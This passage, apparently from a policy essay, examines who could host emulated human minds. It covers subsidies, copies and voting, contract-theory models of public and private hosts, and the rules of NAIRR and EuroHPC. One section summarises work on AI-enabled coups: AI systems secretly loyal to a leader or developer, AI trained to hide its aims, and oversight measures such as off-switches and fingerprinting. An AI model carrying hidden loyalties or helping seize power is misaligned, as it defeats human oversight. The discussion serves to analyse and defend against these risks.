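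### State support, copies and votes

Some emulations could never pay for their own compute at any plausible price. BioEdge quotes Sandberg on emulations that turn out mentally ill or damaged. If nobody may end the life of a human in that condition, the same applies to the emulation, and the result could be a growing number of "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Healthy emulations might also become unable to pay as they aged. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes an economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and give their hardware to more productive ones, unless somebody subsidises the obsolete minds. Competition between hosts would increase this pressure, so in these cases the argument for a public host is much stronger than the argument for a market.

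Hanson expects retirement to be very cheap, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed and a retiree can live slowly. Caplan, in a review for Econlib (2016), complained that Hanson's picture of ems' lives was much too rosy. Hanson's expectation also fits badly with the hardware estimates, because slowing an emulation down frees no memory. Retirees would have to take turns on the hardware, and at November's chip prices, running a retiree for one day in every thousand would cost about $594,000 a year, plus storage. A retiree on that schedule would experience only about five weeks in a century and would need the host to honour the arrangement throughout.

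A more modest promise would be to store everyone the host cannot run. Bostrom and Shulman propose something like this for the most advanced AI systems, suggesting that developers might spend around 0.1% of a system's running costs on preserving it for possible revival. For Marta, that would again be about $594,000 a year. A public host with five places could afford this for many applicants, and its allocation committee would then decide who has to wait instead of who continues to exist.

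A guarantee to run people is harder to keep if they can be copied. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that if each copy had the same claim to a basic income as a human, a rapidly growing population of copies could exhaust a government's revenue, and equal payments would have to fall below what a human needs to live. As possible remedies, it suggests requiring parents to post a bond large enough to support any new mind, or limiting reproduction with a quota of permits. At present prices, a government would struggle to pay long before the population grew that large, since ten copies of Marta would cost nearly $6 billion a year.

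Copies also threaten elections. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either give up "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that people who copy themselves might have to share their own vote with the copies. Marta and nine copies would then each have a tenth of a vote, so she could not win an election by duplicating herself. The rule does not cover copies made by the host. A company or a ministry has no vote to share, so those copies might have none.

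Hanson agrees that "one em one vote" works badly and thinks votes could feasibly be weighted by speed, though this would require intrusive monitoring. Speed-weighted voting would be dangerous on a state-run machine, because the government controls how fast each em runs and could shrink the opposition's vote by slowing down its supporters. Hanson also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among ems than among humans, partly because leaders can run faster than everyone else and fill trusted posts with copies of themselves.

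The republican reply changes once emulations can vote. Chomanski doubts that human voters would care about emulated people, but emulated people certainly would. While emulations are expensive, there will be too few of them to affect an election. If they become cheap, they may outnumber humans, who will then have their own reasons to limit emulations' votes. Ordinary democratic pressure would protect emulations well only if they were numerous but not a majority, so while they are scarce, their rights need to rest on something other than their numbers.

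Bostrom and Shulman disagree with Chomanski about how far the state's power should reach. Because someone could secretly imprison, copy or kill a mind inside a computer, they argue that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of running one, including privately owned machines. They suggest a digital inspector with full access, which would report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its other memories. This addresses a weakness in a free market for hosts, where a kidnapper who has stolen a mind's file can also choose where to run it. But it would also give the government access to every data centre in the country, so an emulated mind could no longer escape an abusive government by changing companies.

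### An invented example: how many hosts, and where

Made-up numbers can show how much the difference between hosts and jurisdictions matters. Suppose that each year, each host has a 0.05 probability of refusing to run Marta, and her government has a 0.02 probability of ordering every host in the country to stop. If these events are independent, the probability that she loses all *n* hosts in one country in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.05^*n*)(1 − 0.02).

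| Invented arrangement | Yearly risk of losing every host |
|---|---|
| One host | 0.069 |
| Three hosts in one country | 0.020 |
| One host in each of two countries | 0.0048 |
| Three hosts in each of two countries | 0.0004 |

Adding a second and third host in the home country removes nearly all the risk from refusals. Further hosts there add almost no protection, because the 0.02 risk from the government remains however many there are. Having one host in each of two countries is therefore safer than having a hundred in the same country. If the odds stayed the same and every year started afresh, the chance of losing every host at least once in 30 years would be about 88% with one host, 46% with three in one country and 1% with three in each of two countries.

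These results depend heavily on the hosts deciding independently. If all three companies would refuse Marta for the same reason, such as her inability to pay, they amount to one host and the risk returns to 0.069. Adding a fourth company that reasoned the same way would not lower it. Adding a public host that decided independently, with the same 0.05 chance of refusing, would lower the risk to 0.022. On these assumptions, public provision is valuable because the public host decides differently from the private ones, but it gives no protection against an order from its own government.

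Governments may not act independently either, because they sign treaties, share intelligence and copy each other's laws. If half the orders in one country came with the same order in the other, the risk with six hosts would be about 0.010, roughly 25 times the figure in the table.

The example also assumes that Marta can take her file with her. If a host that refuses to run her also keeps the file half the time, and there is no other copy, the risk with three hosts in one country rises from 0.020 to about 0.045. She could avoid this by leaving copies with the other hosts in advance, but then more people could steal or misuse them. If each host holding a copy had a 0.01 chance per year of allowing theft or misuse, the yearly risk would be 0.01 with one host and nearly 0.06 with six. For somebody who fears torture more than death, six hosts could be worse than one. Encryption could reduce this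 added risk if the hosts holding spare copies did not also hold the keys.

Finally, the example assumes that every host has room for her. That is unlikely while one person needs 20,000 chips, because an empty place ties up as much hardware as an occupied one. Suppose two countries each built a public site for five people and agreed to keep one place free for refugees from the other. If one government closed its site, four people would need to leave, and the other country could run only one of them.

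## Economic and political models of public and private ownership

A choice of hosts does little for Marta if they all treat her badly, and a host can treat her badly without breaking its contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) modeled this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* to work out which services a government should run itself. Their main example was prisons, where the inmates also cannot leave.

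### What the contract leaves out

In the model, a government can employ a manager to run a facility it owns, or pay a contractor who controls the facility. If a contract could cover everything, the choice would not matter, because the government would write the same terms for both. Real contracts leave some decisions unspecified, and whoever controls the facility makes those decisions.

The manager can put effort *e* into ideas for cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, and effort *i* into ideas for improving quality, which adds *β(i)* net of the cost of providing the improvement. The service is then worth *B*₀ − *b(e)* + *β(i)* to society and costs *C*₀ − *c(e)* + *e* + *i*, where *B*₀ and *C*₀ are the value and cost of the basic service in the contract. The government and the manager can both see these amounts, but neither could prove them in court, so no contract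 can depend on them.

For an emulation, the quality left out of the contract might be running speed or privacy, both listed in a Gizmodo article on Sandberg's concerns about emulations. Speed is easier to put in a contract than privacy, because anyone outside can compare Marta's clock with their own, while the host's own log may be the only record of who has read her memories. A host could save money but weaken her privacy by no longer encrypting her memory while she runs, or by hiring cheaper technicians without vetting them. It could improve her privacy by inventing a way to repair faults without opening her memory.

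A contractor can cut costs without approval and keeps the whole saving. The contractor earns nothing from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay for it, so the two bargain and split its value equally. A public manager needs approval for both cost cuts and improvements, so bargaining over a cost cut takes into account the damage to quality as well as the saving. The manager is in a weaker position than the contractor because the government could hire a replacement and still get a share 1 − λ of the value of the manager's ideas. The manager and the government therefore bargain only over the remaining share, λ, and the manager gets half of it.

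In every case the person in charge stops when another dollar of effort would bring in only a dollar. If *c′(e)* is the saving from the next dollar of effort, and *b′(e)* and *β′(i)* are the corresponding changes in quality, the conditions are:

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c′(e)* − *b′(e)* = 1 | *β′(i)* = 1 |
| Private contractor | *c′(e)* = 1 | ½ *β′(i)* = 1 |
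| Public manager | (λ/2)[*c′(e)* − *b′(e)*] = 1 | (λ/2) *β′(i)* = 1 |

The contractor cuts costs too far because the damage term *b′(e)* is missing from its first condition. It also improves quality too little, because half the reward goes to the government. A public manager does too little cost-cutting and too little quality improvement, and improves quality even less than the contractor does unless λ is 1, meaning the manager is irreplaceable. Private provision is therefore always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be better or worse.

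### An invented example: Marta's privacy

Suppose that, in millions of dollars a year, cost-cutting saves 12√*e*, improvements are worth 8√*i*, and λ is 0.5. A private host's first condition becomes 6/√*e* = 1, so it spends $36 million of effort and saves $72 million. That is about 12% of the $594 million that Marta's chips cost at November's prices. For comparison, Hart and colleagues estimate that private prisons save perhaps 10%. Suppose also that every dollar saved destroys either 25 or 75 cents' worth of privacy.

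| $ million a year | Saving | Privacy lost | Improvements | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25 cents lost per dollar saved** | | | | | |
| Best for society | 54 | 13.5 | 32 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| Private host | 72 | 18 | 16 | 40 | 30 |
| Public host | 13.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| **75 cents lost per dollar saved** | | | | | |
| Best for society | 18 | 13.5 | 32 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Private host | 72 | 54 | 16 | 40 | −6 |
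| Public host | 4.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 1.1 | 8 |

The private host makes the same cuts in both cases because it bears none of the damage. With these numbers, the public host is the better choice once each dollar saved destroys more than about 52 cents of privacy. That threshold falls to 33 cents if the public manager is irreplaceable and rises towards 67 cents as λ approaches zero. Below about 14 cents, the private host gives Marta better privacy as well as lower costs, because its improvements add more privacy than its cuts destroy.

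This argument depends on counting Marta's privacy as a loss. Hart and colleagues assume that the government cares about the welfare of everyone except the manager. If the law treats Marta as equipment, her lost privacy does not count as damage, so every cost cut looks harmless and private hosting comes out better in the model, however badly the host treats her.

### Residents who cannot leave

Competition can correct the contractor's incentives. If residents can judge quality and choose among private hosts, a host that damages their privacy has to lower its price to keep them, and one that improves it can charge more. Hart and colleagues show that under perfect competition a private host does what is best for society, and a public manager does worse. The model therefore supports public provision most strongly when residents cannot leave.

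Competition also protects residents only if they can tell when a host is treating them badly. Hart and colleagues expect competition to work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell that a hospital has saved money by withholding care. Marta would notice from her clients' messages if her host slowed her down, so competition could protect her speed, but it would protect her privacy much less because a breach would be harder for her to detect.

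Prison contracts show that routine services are easier to specify in writing than the use of force. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, has 463 standards for them. Its food standards cover the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals, but its standard on physical force is mostly that guards should use it as a last resort. A contract for running an emulated mind such as Marta could specify her speed and how often the host backs her up, but it would be hard to define when a technician may alter her mind to fix an urgent fault.

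Hart and colleagues had little evidence on whether such gaps do harm. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The prisons may have recorded injuries differently, however. A survey of women's prisons in New Mexico favoured the private one. At an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor ESMOR had won the work with a low bid that assumed cheap staff. It hired former warehouse guards, who ran away when a riot broke out in 1995 and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract's training terms, which the government had not enforced. Hart and colleagues thought there was a plausible theoretical case against private prisons, especially maximum-security ones.

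Their argument about armies may matter more for emulations. A government that suspects a general of planning a coup can dismiss him, but it would have to wait for a private army to break its contract, and by then it might be too late. Deleting or secretly copying a person is as hard to undo as a coup. A public body could remove a host's manager on suspicion, whereas a contractor could stay in control of Marta's file until somebody proved a breach.

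On the other hand, there is enormous room to improve the hosting of emulations, whereas Hart and colleagues thought there was little room to improve prisons. Halving the memory Marta needs would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and in the model a private firm has the stronger incentive to find a way to do it. Governments deal with a similar conflict in defence by buying weapons from private companies, because they can specify and test performance, but keeping the armed forces public. A public host could likewise buy chips and software from private firms while running the machines itself and keeping control of the keys.

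### When the government has its own aims

Hart and colleagues briefly drop the assumption that the government is benevolent. A politician who takes bribes will privatise too much, because a company will pay a bribe to get a profitable contract, while a future public manager with no job security will pay nothing. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs will privatise too little.

Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Politicians and Firms*, model a politician who wants a firm to hire unneeded workers because those workers will vote for the government. Subsidies can pay for this, and the politician minds the expense less than a private owner would because the money is the public's. Politicians can also grant other favours. Shleifer and Vishny mention African rulers who kept food cheap in the cities to prevent riots. The obvious favour at a host with five places for emulations would be one of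 those places.

If the politician controls hiring and nobody can pay bribes, the net cost to the Treasury is *T* = *wL* − απ, where *wL* is the cost of the favours, π is the firm's profit before that cost, and α is private owners' share of the profit. Suppose a host makes $1.2 billion a year, and a minister wants it to run two political allies at $594 million each. If the state owns the host, the Treasury loses nearly $1.2 billion in profits. If private shareholders own it but the minister controls admissions through regulation, the shareholders bear the loss and the Treasury pays nothing. Heavy regulation of a private host could therefore lead to more favouritism than state ownership would.

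Moving control from the politician to the firm's managers reduces the favours, even if the Treasury still owns the firm. This supports having an independent agency decide who gets a place on public machines. Moving control also raises subsidies in the model, because the politician now has to buy favours instead of ordering them. If politicians and managers can exchange bribes freely, neither ownership nor control affects the number of favours, since the two sides agree on whatever number suits them jointly and one compensates the other in cash.

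Politicians in the model always prefer to keep control, so an agency's independence would need protection from the government that created it. Shleifer and Vishny contrast France, where a strong civil service limited what a new government could do with state firms, with Greece, where all employees of public enterprises were replaced when the opposition won an election. Emulated officials who lost their jobs this way might also lose the machines they run on.

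Shleifer and Vishny assume what politicians want instead of deriving it from a model of elections, and they support their theory mainly with examples of badly run state firms. Their work is therefore more useful for identifying which controls a minister could abuse than for estimating how often ministers abuse them. Estimating that requires data on actual state and private owners.

### A public option

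In *The Public Option* (2019), the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott made the general case for public options, in which the government guarantees access to a service at a controlled price. Private firms then have to treat their customers at least as well as the public service would.

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, apply the idea to AI models. They argue that a public service can set a minimum standard and prevent common abuses of market power, and that running one teaches officials things they would not learn by regulating companies. An agency that had hosted even one emulation would know what a proper backup costs and be able to judge whether a company's explanation for downtime was credible.

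In the invented example with 75 cents of damage, Marta's privacy with the public host is worth $4.6 million more than the basic contract provides, and with the private host $38 million less. If she can see the difference and move, the private host can keep her only by limiting its cuts to about $15 million, assuming it keeps making the same improvements. The net gain is then about $14 million a year, more than either host achieves alone. The public host thus improves her life even though the private host still runs her. Chomanski wanted this kind of pressure from competing protectors, but here one competitor does not need to make a profit.

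The threat works only if the public host has room for Marta. Keeping a place empty would still cost $594 million a year. In this example, the gain would be about $20 million for each person the place protected, so it would have to protect about 30 people to justify its cost. A government could reduce the cost by using the reserved chips for work that can stop at short notice, such as climate models, but Marta would then depend on someone stopping that work when she arrived.

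Vincent and colleagues think the biggest risk may be irrelevance, because people will use a public service only if it is good, or at least competitive. They also suggest that public operators may care more about giving everyone some service than about keeping it consistent. A chatbot might then answer more slowly at busy times, while Marta could spend much of the year switched off so that other residents could run.

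Private hosts might also take the residents who pay well and leave the rest to the state. Hart and colleagues describe similar worries about school vouchers and note that public hospitals in the United States mainly treat the poor. A public host full of people who cannot pay would still be valuable, but it would put little pressure on private hosts, which would be glad to lose those residents. Its residents would also have few powerful allies when the legislature set the budget.

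The public option could instead become a monopoly. A generous subsidy could drive private hosts out of business, and so could regulations set by a government that runs a host itself.

### If the government hosts its own workforce

A government that runs emulated minds on its own compute could put them to work as well as mistreat them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines a related danger in a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and that AI systems able to replace those people would remove this check.

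"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors. Leaders could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Someone, most likely an executive at an AI company, could build systems with a secret loyalty and sell them to the government. And a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Heads of state are among the most likely plotters because they already have much of the authority they would need. A president who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to demand that military AI obey presidential orders, and can cite national security to get access that others lack. In a war or an emergency, few people would be able to refuse.

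Davidson and co-authors advise governments to obtain military AI from several independent providers, so that no single provider could subvert most of it. Buying from several manufacturers is not enough if they all use AI from the same project to design their systems. They also advise against merging a country's AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. They accept that a merger could improve security and ease competitive pressure, but it would leave nobody outside the project skilled enough to check it for secret loyalties.

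If a leader staffed a ministry with copies of one official, the leader would choose that official for loyalty, and any copy that considered disobeying would know who controlled the computer it ran on. A government that owned the only suitable hardware would also decide whether anyone else could have such a staff. Spreading the copies across three companies' data centres would not make them independent, because an argument or threat that worked on one would probably work on all of them. A government that wanted independent staff would need to copy different people as well as use different hosts.

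The concern about secret loyalties applies less closely to emulations than to AI systems, because researchers can already train an AI system to hide its aims but nobody knows how to write a hidden aim into a scanned brain. A plotter would find it easier to scan a person who already had one. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of a finished AI model so that inspectors can later check whether anyone has altered it. That would work for Marta's archived scan but not for Marta herself, because a running emulation that can learn changes with every new memory.

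The comparison between emulations and AI systems is weakest on how many could be run. Davidson and co-authors expect that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each thinking much faster than a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation would run at no more than about five times human speed. A staff of 1,000 emulations would need 20 million chips, half the projected world stock, and a leader with that much hardware could run far more AI workers on it. Until emulations need much less hardware, someone attempting a coup is more likely to hold them hostage than to use them to seize power.

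Emulations may also refuse to work. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) discusses an emulation that stops working on its project because it no longer sees the value, and whether a contract that only its original signed would bind it. An emulated civil servant could refuse an illegal order for the same reasons as the person who was scanned. An emulated civil service might therefore be a better check on a leader than an AI one, provided the leader could not punish refusal by switching emulations off.

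Some safeguards against AI coups would make that punishment easier. Davidson and co-authors want AI projects to keep and review records of how people use their systems, and they want autonomous weapons to have remote off-switches that work without the AI's cooperation. An inspector who applied the same rules to emulated officials would read their thoughts and hold a switch that could kill them. It would be better to record what the officials do on government networks and leave their memories alone. The emergency switch could cut their connection to those networks instead of their power, which would stop a coup just as well.

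### Property in processor time

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the safety of emulation for the world as a whole depends much on whether defenders or attackers have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processor time is easy to steal. Similarly, publishing emulation methods and software helps if the computers are secure but may be dangerous if they are not. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness.

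A stolen emulation would be easier to hide if it needed fewer chips. If a copy of Marta needed 20,000 chips, a thief would have to hijack a fifth of a 100,000-chip site without the owner noticing. If she needed only 15, the thief could hide her almost anywhere. Secure hardware will therefore matter more as the number of chips needed to run an emulation falls.

Security against thieves does not protect emulated people from the owner of the machine they run on. They would be safer if they owned their compute allocations, instead of holding grants that a committee could decline to renew. A minister who wanted to give someone's place to a supporter would then have to take it away in open court. But a permanent right would commit the government to paying for each person's chips for as long as that person lived, and few legislatures would promise that to more than a handful of people.

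## Records of existing programmes: public computing in the United States and Europe

Public computing programmes in the United States and Europe grant their users processor time for a few months or a year. A government that agreed to run Marta would probably start from a programme it already had, although nobody designed these programmes to run emulated people. Their rules therefore give some idea of who would control the machines she ran on, how long she could use them and who could remove her.

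### NAIRR: public machines and donated time

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, under an executive order President Biden signed in 2023, according to MeriTalk. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds university research, leads it. NSF works with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to its call for an operator, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Davies and Vipra put the federal contribution to the pilot at $30 million and the private contribution at $80 million. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donating cloud credits and other resources.

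Universities run most of the NAIRR Pilot's publicly funded machines, the Department of Energy contributes others, and companies keep ownership of theirs. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists what applicants could request in January 2026. The publicly funded part included 1,360 H100-class processors at five university centres, and the largest group, in Texas, had 608. Nagar and Eaves estimated in August 2025 that the whole programme had the computing power of about 5,000 H100s. They thought this was too little for the country's researchers, and it is a quarter of what Marta would need.

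Adding more sites of this size would not help Marta, because all her chips have to stay synchronised. A signal in optical fibre takes more than 12 milliseconds to travel from San Diego to Illinois, and in that time her brain should have advanced by over 120 steps. NAIRR gives access to many small sites rather than the one very large site an emulation needs.

To get computing time, a researcher at a US-based organisation submits a proposal of up to three pages for a project that involves some AI. At least two reviewers judge how well it fits the programme's themes, whether the team is ready to start and whether it is likely to make progress soon. A committee then matches successful proposals to machines and may reduce the amount of time. Applicants hear within three months. They must use their allocation within 12 months, report on their progress and make their research products openly available.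 Projects were previously expected to finish within six months, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* from 2024. Start-up grants, for people who want to test their software first, last up to three months. A separate track serves university courses.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but it continued, and in September NSF set up an operations centre to make it a lasting service. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on an award of $35 million over five years. (Some press reports in 2025 gave $35 million as the annual figure.) The award, which comes to $7 million a year, pays for coordination, a single web portal,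 training and user support, but not for a large new machine.

Use of the programme has grown steadily. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counted more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, and by September 2026 Bruch put the total at about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. The programme could serve so many on a small budget partly because its allocations are short. If the first few teams had kept their processors indefinitely, much less would have been left for the others.

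### A yearly budget and an unfinished bill

NAIRR's money comes out of larger NSF budgets. The NSF office responsible for it spent $249 million on about 380 awards in the 2025 fiscal year, according to NSF slides (2026). *NSF Brief February 2026*, from the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026), puts NSF's total spending on AI researchers and infrastructure at $700 million a year. At November's chip prices, the office's entire budget would run Marta for about five months.

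Congress decides each year whether the money continues. For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's funding by 56.9% (Congressional Research Service, *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*), but Congress largely refused. The administration then proposed nearly the same cut for 2027, from about $8.75 billion to $4 billion, according to *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. AAU notes that the 2027 proposal includes substantial cuts even to AI programmes, which the administration calls a priority.

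This record gives some support to people who trust public institutions, because the legislature stopped the executive from halving the agency's budget. But someone living on NSF's machines would have faced serious proposals to cut her host's funding two years in a row. Such a cut would be worse for Marta, who can't run on half her chips, than for a laboratory, which can do fewer experiments.

The CREATE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would give NAIRR a basis in law. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate version in April 2026. The House Science Committee approved the House version by 29 votes to 0 in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists that vote as the latest stage. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January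 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year and to create an office to draw up its budget, set its procedures and run an application process. Researchers, teachers and students at American universities, non-profits and some small businesses could apply, as could federal employees who needed it for their work. The office could charge fees if it kept a free tier and research remained the main purpose. It could keep those fees and spend them without asking Congress again, which would make it slightly less dependent on the yearly budget.

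But the bill authorises no specific sum, and it gives no user a right to continued access. Passing it would make the programme harder to abolish, but it wouldn't make any individual allocation more secure. Marta's best chance of admission is a clause that lets the directors of NSF and the White House science office declare other organisations eligible. A trust that looked after her could ask them to declare it eligible. Both directors are presidential appointees, so the executive would decide whether she got in.

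### EuroHPC and the AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body that buys supercomputers and shares them among countries. Its governing board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). The EU provides half the money and the participating states together provide the other half. Davies and Vipra report that EuroHPC reserves half the computing time for researchers from across the EU and lets member states decide who gets the rest.

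This would be better for Marta than a host that answers to one government. No single country controls the board, and if one allocating body refused her, she could apply to the other for time on the same machine. But the country where the machine stands would still control its electricity supply and the law that applies to it, so she could lose access through both bodies at once.

By July 2026 EuroHPC had deployed 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 AI Factories. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with training, data and advice, mainly for start-ups and other small companies. The largest should have around 25,000 advanced processors each, about enough for one emulation if the machine runs nothing else. Users apply through several tracks. Researchers and small companies generally pay nothing.

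| Track | Purpose | Length of allocation | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testing how software scales | 2 or 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Development | Writing and improving code | 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Regular | Large research projects | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme scale | The largest research projects | 12 months | 6 months |
| AI and data-intensive | Research that uses AI | 12 months | 1 month |
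| Fast lane | Companies, up to 50,000 processor-hours | Up to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large scale | Companies, over 50,000 processor-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days |

The table's figures for companies come from *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a study by Interface, a European technology policy think tank. The fast lane's maximum of 50,000 processor-hours is large for a start-up, but it would run Marta for only two and a half hours. Running her for a year would take about 175 million processor-hours.

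Only the extreme-scale track seems intended for requests that large. It accepts applications twice a year and takes six months to review them. If the two deadlines are evenly spaced, Marta's sponsors would have to submit each renewal no later than halfway through the current year, and the answer would arrive just as her compute time ran out. If the review took a week longer than planned, she would be switched off for that week.

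Interface examined the 13 AI Factories that EuroHPC had selected before October 2025. It compared their hardware and access rules, sorted the members of each consortium by type, and checked each location against an EU scoreboard of regional innovation. Universities and research institutes dominated, and only two consortia had neither. Slightly more than half included a private partner or an organisation that supports private companies. Nine factories said they would serve at least five industries, and only one, in Stuttgart, focused entirely on what its region is known for.

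Interface concluded that the factories would serve researchers well but would not be enough to boost commercial AI, partly because of the 12-month limit. A company whose plans change may have to reapply and wait, whereas it could keep using a private cloud for as long as it paid. Interface studied how the factories were set up rather than what their users achieved, and many of the sites had yet to open, but its point about reapplying depends only on the published rules. Having to reapply also matters more for an emulation than for a company, because a company that fails to renew can usually afford to rent compute elsewhere.

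The make-up of the consortia is more encouraging, because research institutions run most of these machines and a company would have trouble using them for its own ends. But Interface found that the division of responsibilities within the consortia was not yet fully clear. Marta's lawyers would want that settled before she ran on one of these machines, because it would determine who controlled access to her file.

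### Gigafactories: public customers, private hosts

AI gigafactories, the next stage of the European plan, are each supposed to have more than 100,000 advanced processors. They would be the first European sites large enough to run an emulation and still have most of their capacity left for other users. Unlike in earlier stages, Europe does not plan to own the machines.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a late draft of the law, put the cost of one gigafactory at €3 billion to €5 billion and said that this cost required a more market-driven approach. The final regulation, adopted in January 2026, extended EuroHPC's mandate to cover gigafactories. In July EuroHPC invited bids, as described in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

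Under the call, industry-led consortia will build and operate up to seven gigafactories, and EuroHPC and the participating states will buy access time from them. These public bodies will be anchor customers, whose large early commitments make it easier for the consortia to raise the rest of the money. EuroHPC hopes this will attract more than €20 billion of private investment. Bids were due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners early in 2027, and they should start operating within 18 months.

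EuroHPC JU explained how the purchase works in guidance it wrote before the call. Where the two differ, the call takes precedence. A consortium can ask for the public money either upfront, as a contribution to its computing equipment, or as regular payments for guaranteed access time. In both cases, the EU and the member states receive a percentage of the site's capacity for five years. The EU's contribution can be worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host country has to match it. Each country decides how to allocate the time it receives.

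If each funder receives capacity in proportion to its funding, the EU's 17% of a 100,000-chip site is 17,000 chips, slightly fewer than Marta needs. The host country's share would be about the same size. She could therefore run in a gigafactory at public expense only if the EU and the host country pooled their shares and gave her more than half of the total, which would leave too little for a second emulation.

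Her position would be worse after the five years. The draft regulation requires a consortium to last at least five years, and the guidance promises the public side capacity for the same period. Neither document obliges anyone to keep running a particular user afterwards. Most of the public money is supposed to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

Under the guidance, member states must also promise their money before the bidding opens, and they have no say in evaluating the bids. This is meant to avoid a finding that the choice of host is "imputable" to a state, presumably because EU law restricts the aid that states can give to companies. It is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it means that Marta's government could end up paying a host it did not choose.

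Once EuroHPC has chosen a consortium, a hosting agreement will bind the consortium to finish the phases that the public bodies have paid for. If the consortium fails, it may face penalties or lose the contract. The threat of termination is useful to a buyer of processor time, but carrying it out would amount to evicting any emulations living on the machines. A contract for hosting emulations would therefore need to specify who takes over the site and keeps them running.

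### Britain and California

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers access to publicly funded machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. In February 2025, Davies and Vipra described a policy that had repeatedly changed direction. The government had paused an exascale supercomputer, estimated to cost £900 million over five to six years, then renewed its commitment to public computing after industry and researchers protested. By October 2025, Interface was citing a £750 million investment in a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees blamed the lack of a long-term plan, which forces scientists to argue for every new national machine from the beginning. Isambard-AI's design would better suit a permanent host, because engineers can upgrade parts of its modular data centre without replacing the whole. Marta would need each new machine to be working before the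 old one shut down, whereas a researcher can wait out a gap between them.

California's CalCompute is still mostly a plan. When Nagar and Eaves wrote about it in August 2025, it was part of a bill, SB-53, that proposed a public cluster for researchers and start-ups but only set up a commission to study it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that September, but the act bought no machines. Because the legislature left the details open, CalCompute's planners could in principle write rules for users who need to run indefinitely. Adding such rules would be much harder in a programme that already had hundreds of projects waiting. However, the planners have no obvious reason to write them while the expected users are laboratories and small companies.

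### Allocations for projects

| | NAIRR | EuroHPC supercomputers and AI Factories | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | Universities, federal agencies and companies | EuroHPC and its national partners | Industry-led consortia |
| Who pays | NSF, other agencies and private donors | The EU and participating states, half each | Mostly private investors, with the EU and states as customers |
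| Who decides access | Reviewers, then a committee that includes every supplier | EuroHPC for half the time, member states for the rest | The EU and states for their shares, the consortium for the rest |
| For how long | Up to 12 months | Up to 12 months | Public share lasts five years |
| For what uses | Research and teaching with AI | Research, and AI development by companies | Training and running large AI models |
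| Who can end it | Congress, NSF, or each donor for its own part | The EU and participating states | The consortium or its public customers, within the contract |

Whatever her legal status, Marta could apply to NAIRR herself only if she was a researcher, teacher or student. Otherwise, a professor would have to apply with Marta as the project. If that professor retired, lost interest or moved to a university abroad, Marta's place would depend on finding another professor.

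Her professor would also have trouble answering the reviewers, who want to know what progress the project will make in the near term. Marta might produce no publishable results and still have every reason to go on living. If she did produce results, the programme's rule that research products must be openly available could become dangerous. A simulated brain is an obvious research product, and openly releasing Marta's file would let anyone run her. An ethics board would presumably object, but the rule has no exception for data that is also a person.

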